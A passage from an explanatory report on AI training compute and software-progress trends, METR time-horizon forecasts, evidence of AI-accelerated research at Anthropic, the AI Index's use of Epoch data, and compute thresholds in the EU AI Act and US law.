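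The change is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the regularly updated version of the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, versus 6 for non-reasoning models. The *Rosetta Stone* paper found that extrapolating the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the paper's best-fitting break in the trend falls in the spring of 2024, several months before o1, so reasoning may not explain the whole acceleration.

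GPT-5 shows that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. With new reasoning methods in post-training, developers could match a model's performance using roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieves as much as GPT-4.5 did with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

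*Rosetta Stone* scores GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. At the paper's average return to compute, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its training compute to reach GPT-5's score by scaling alone. Estimates from the three families of Llama models behind that average range from 16 to about 100 times. But GPT-5 came six months later and used less physical compute, so algorithmic progress of 2.7x a year would have given it at most 1.6 times GPT-4.5's effective compute.

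OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time than competition allowed. OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months.

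These reasons are partly temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Epoch thought this pace could last little more than a year before post-training cost about as much as pre-training. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026, but the largest training run known to Epoch that month was still Grok 4's.

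### Newer estimates of software progress

Studies that include some post-training usually find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6x a year. Its range is 1x to 50x, mostly because of uncertainty about how much extra compute improves capability. MIRI's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by 16x to 60x a year from 2023 to 2025.

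Matching a capability can take much less compute than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so fast catch-up doesn't mean the frontier is advancing equally fast.

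In the February 2026 essay, Anson Ho's best guess is that software progress across all stages of training is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he stresses how uncertain this is. His estimate is the latest overall one among the work in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Based on updated data, the essay also gives the 2024 paper a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, around the same central estimate of 3x.

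Gains of 10x a year are hard to explain by better algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though their designs are fairly similar. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits better training data with most of the gain, and notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Ho finds this plausible but isn't sure the estimates support it, because some studies find rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models. The 2024 paper's equation doesn't distinguish cleaner data from better use of the same data, so it can't settle the matter.

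This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. The efficiency of running AI systems matters most in this model. Tadepalli estimates, partly from data on training, that it improves about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

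## How forecasters, the AI Index and governments use the data

Forecasters can estimate a future model's effective compute from trends in computing power and algorithms. To predict when AI will reach a given capability, they also need a rule that converts effective compute into performance. Many recent forecasts take that rule from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then finds the task length that an AI completes in half of its attempts, which it calls the AI's time horizon. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and from 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of frontier models doubled roughly every seven months.

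### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a compute slowdown would do to this trend. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, so that

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimate it at about 0.45, so a developer that used ten times the compute with the same algorithms would get a time horizon 2.8 times as long.

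Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In the model, ideas get harder to find, and algorithmic growth settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute, so both terms in the brackets rise and fall with compute growth. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, say from 5x a year to 2.2x, growth in the time horizon halves too. The doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen, and a hundredfold increase takes nearly eight years instead of four.

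Whitfill and colleagues estimated past compute by combining OpenAI's tax filings with Epoch's spending data, then converting dollars to FLOP by running the cost method of Cottier, Rahman and colleagues in reverse. They based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows.

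If compute growth halves but developers keep hiring researchers, growth in the time horizon still falls by about 45%, instead of 50%.

The estimate of γ is less certain. The team based it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains leveled off somewhat in the largest models. When the team accounted for this leveling off, the projected delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

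### Other forecasts that start from compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also ties effective compute to METR's time horizons. The forecasters guess the time horizon at which an AI could replace a project's entire coding staff, and extrapolate METR's trend to find the effective compute this would take. They then simulate how fast a leading developer reaches that level, with AI doing a growing share of the research. The model's median for this milestone was 2032, while their April 2025 version gave 2027 to 2028.

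Most of that shift came from a new treatment of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself, and less came from new evidence. Slower compute growth would delay the milestone by shrinking both training runs and experiments. But in most of the simulations, most progress comes from software, so the delay depends heavily on how well researchers can manage with fewer experiments.

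Updating a model's inputs alone can move its forecast by years. Tom Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures forecasters also give some weight to an Epoch dataset on revenue. Leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing 4.1x annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They call the method somewhat silly because every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off.

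*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, projects growth in effective compute but gives no date. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, citing Epoch's compute trend and the 2024 study of language models that Rahman co-wrote, among other sources. The product is 11.25x a year, which the paper rounds down to 10x, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. If the exponential growth rate of physical compute halved and algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, effective compute would grow 5.8x a year. Over a decade that is about 44-million-fold, compared with 32-billion-fold at the unrounded 11.25x.

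Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more capable AI would become with ten billion times the effective compute. Capability would rise linearly over time if each equal step takes a constant multiple of compute, or exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute. In either case, they expect today's abilities to become cheap. They expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least 4x a year even without growth in investment, bringing a $1 billion job below $1,000 in ten years.

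Compute growth matters less in models where AI does much of the research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between the automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan sets this period at 18 months, following the AI Futures Project. In the model, compute doubles every six months, a rate Gan takes from a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch and colleagues. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, and also rises tenfold as the AI improves. In Gan's equations, halving compute growth from the start would lengthen the period only to about 22 months.

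### How well compute predicts time horizons

Few AI systems have public figures for both compute and time horizon. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 selected systems up to August 12, 2026. It found compute estimates for 43 and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked a compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

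The sample doesn't include every model, but METR mostly tests closed models whose developers keep compute secret, so a forecaster can't treat the missing compute figures as random. To get around this, Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models' time horizons themselves, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks.

Revisions to the test are another problem. Costa found that, for seven systems METR scored on both versions of its task suite, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though the interval runs from just over 2-fold to 2.6-fold. A forecaster who combined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

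Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose fairly steadily outside the 2-to-30-minute range, and they don't dispute the exponential trend. But the Llama models are roughly of GPT-4's generation, so the estimate of γ may depend partly on the range where gains came easily.

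The trend may also break. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, half the old figure. If time horizons grew in proportion to compute, the doubling time for compute would have had to halve too, for example through growth rising from 5x a year to 25x. Epoch's records don't show such a rise, but they can't rule it out because of secrecy about the newest models.

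Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows how hard it is to explain a break in a trend afterwards. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but gave no details, and the forecaster thought a larger training run was another likely factor. Outsiders would need to know how much compute the training used to tell the two apart.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* concedes much of this, granting that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real work. It argues that quantitative extrapolation has probably done better than intuition alone, and that METR's series is the best available. One of the forecasters still set his own timelines about a year and a half longer than the model's, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Costa also thinks dated forecasts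 are possible if forecasters state which version of which test they are predicting. These replies are fair, but they only support extrapolating for a few years, and the models above often go further.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most serious challenge to forecasts based on compute came in November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. Using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4x when it included other companies' models.

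Lorica reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

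If the finding is right, AI is helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that software is only one part of effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by more than the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (The figure is 2.7 if compute grows 5x a year and software had been growing 10x.) Software progress also depends on experiments as well as researchers' labor, and Cotra estimates that AI must be multiplying that labor roughly tenfold, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

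Even with training compute ruled out, compute could still explain some of the acceleration, because experiments also use chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving a developer's research compute while keeping its labor constant would reduce its software progress by about 27%.

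A third explanation, which doesn't involve help from AI, is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, because three of its four measures showed a clear acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. But Epoch published that analysis in April, before most of the period in which METR thinks AI's help became the main cause.

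The explanations have different consequences for forecasters. A late switch to reasoning models would be a single step up, after which progress could continue at a steady rate. If AI's labor is the main cause, the rate may keep rising, and Whitfill and colleagues' forecast no longer applies, as they acknowledge, because they assume that compute rather than labor limits research. If Tadepalli is right, compute remains a strong constraint, and forecasters would want to know how much of it goes to experiments. Epoch's figures for final training runs don't include that compute.

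### The AI Index and policy reports

Stanford's AI Index brought Epoch's cost estimates to a much wider audience. The AI Index team worked with Epoch on the 2024 edition, which estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. Two members of that team, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, also co-authored the cost study with Cottier and Rahman. The AI Index's figure for GPT-4 is about twice the study's $40 million because it is based on cloud rental prices instead of amortized cost.

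The 2025 AI Index continued its series of training cost estimates, putting Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million. It also used Epoch's database to count notable models from 2024 by region, finding 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. Epoch's uneven coverage affects these counts more than it affects the cost trend.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, advised by an expert panel nominated by 30 countries, also used Epoch's data to describe growth in training compute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report for policymakers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that compute-based models and prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s, while the median in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for a similar milestone. They think compute trends are informative and suggest expanding Epoch's tracking. They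 also want independent researchers to test influential forecasting models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments against planning around a single date. They prefer forecasts that show how timelines change under different levels of investment, which is the kind of result Whitfill and colleagues provide. They also suggest setting triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

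### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later.

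In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law has been in force since January 2026.

Rahman, Owen and You published Epoch's list of large-scale models in April 2024, and cited Biden's order and the EU's rules as a reason for tracking such models. The list did not prompt the original thresholds, because Biden had already signed his order and EU negotiators had already agreed on theirs.

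A fixed threshold covers more models every year. In 2023, GPT-4 was already at about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's mid-2025 list put 33 models above that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would roughly double each year.

Two trends drive the increase. The compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year, or tenfold in about 17 months, so these runs soon exceed any fixed threshold. Chips also keep improving, so the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP halves about every two years and more developers can afford one. As a result, a rule written for a handful of leading companies comes to cover many ordinary models.

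Lawmakers can limit this. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, and California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. At 3x a year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 about two years later. A regulator that raised the threshold in step with the largest training runs would therefore stop covering models as capable as those it once considered risky.

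Compute growth also affects proposals to slow AI development. In Gan's model, a developer pauses work on new capabilities for a year and does safety research instead. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can resume capabilities work at the original pace with an eighth of its chips, down from half before the pause, and use the rest for safety research or customers. If compute only doubled in a year, it would need a quarter of its chips.
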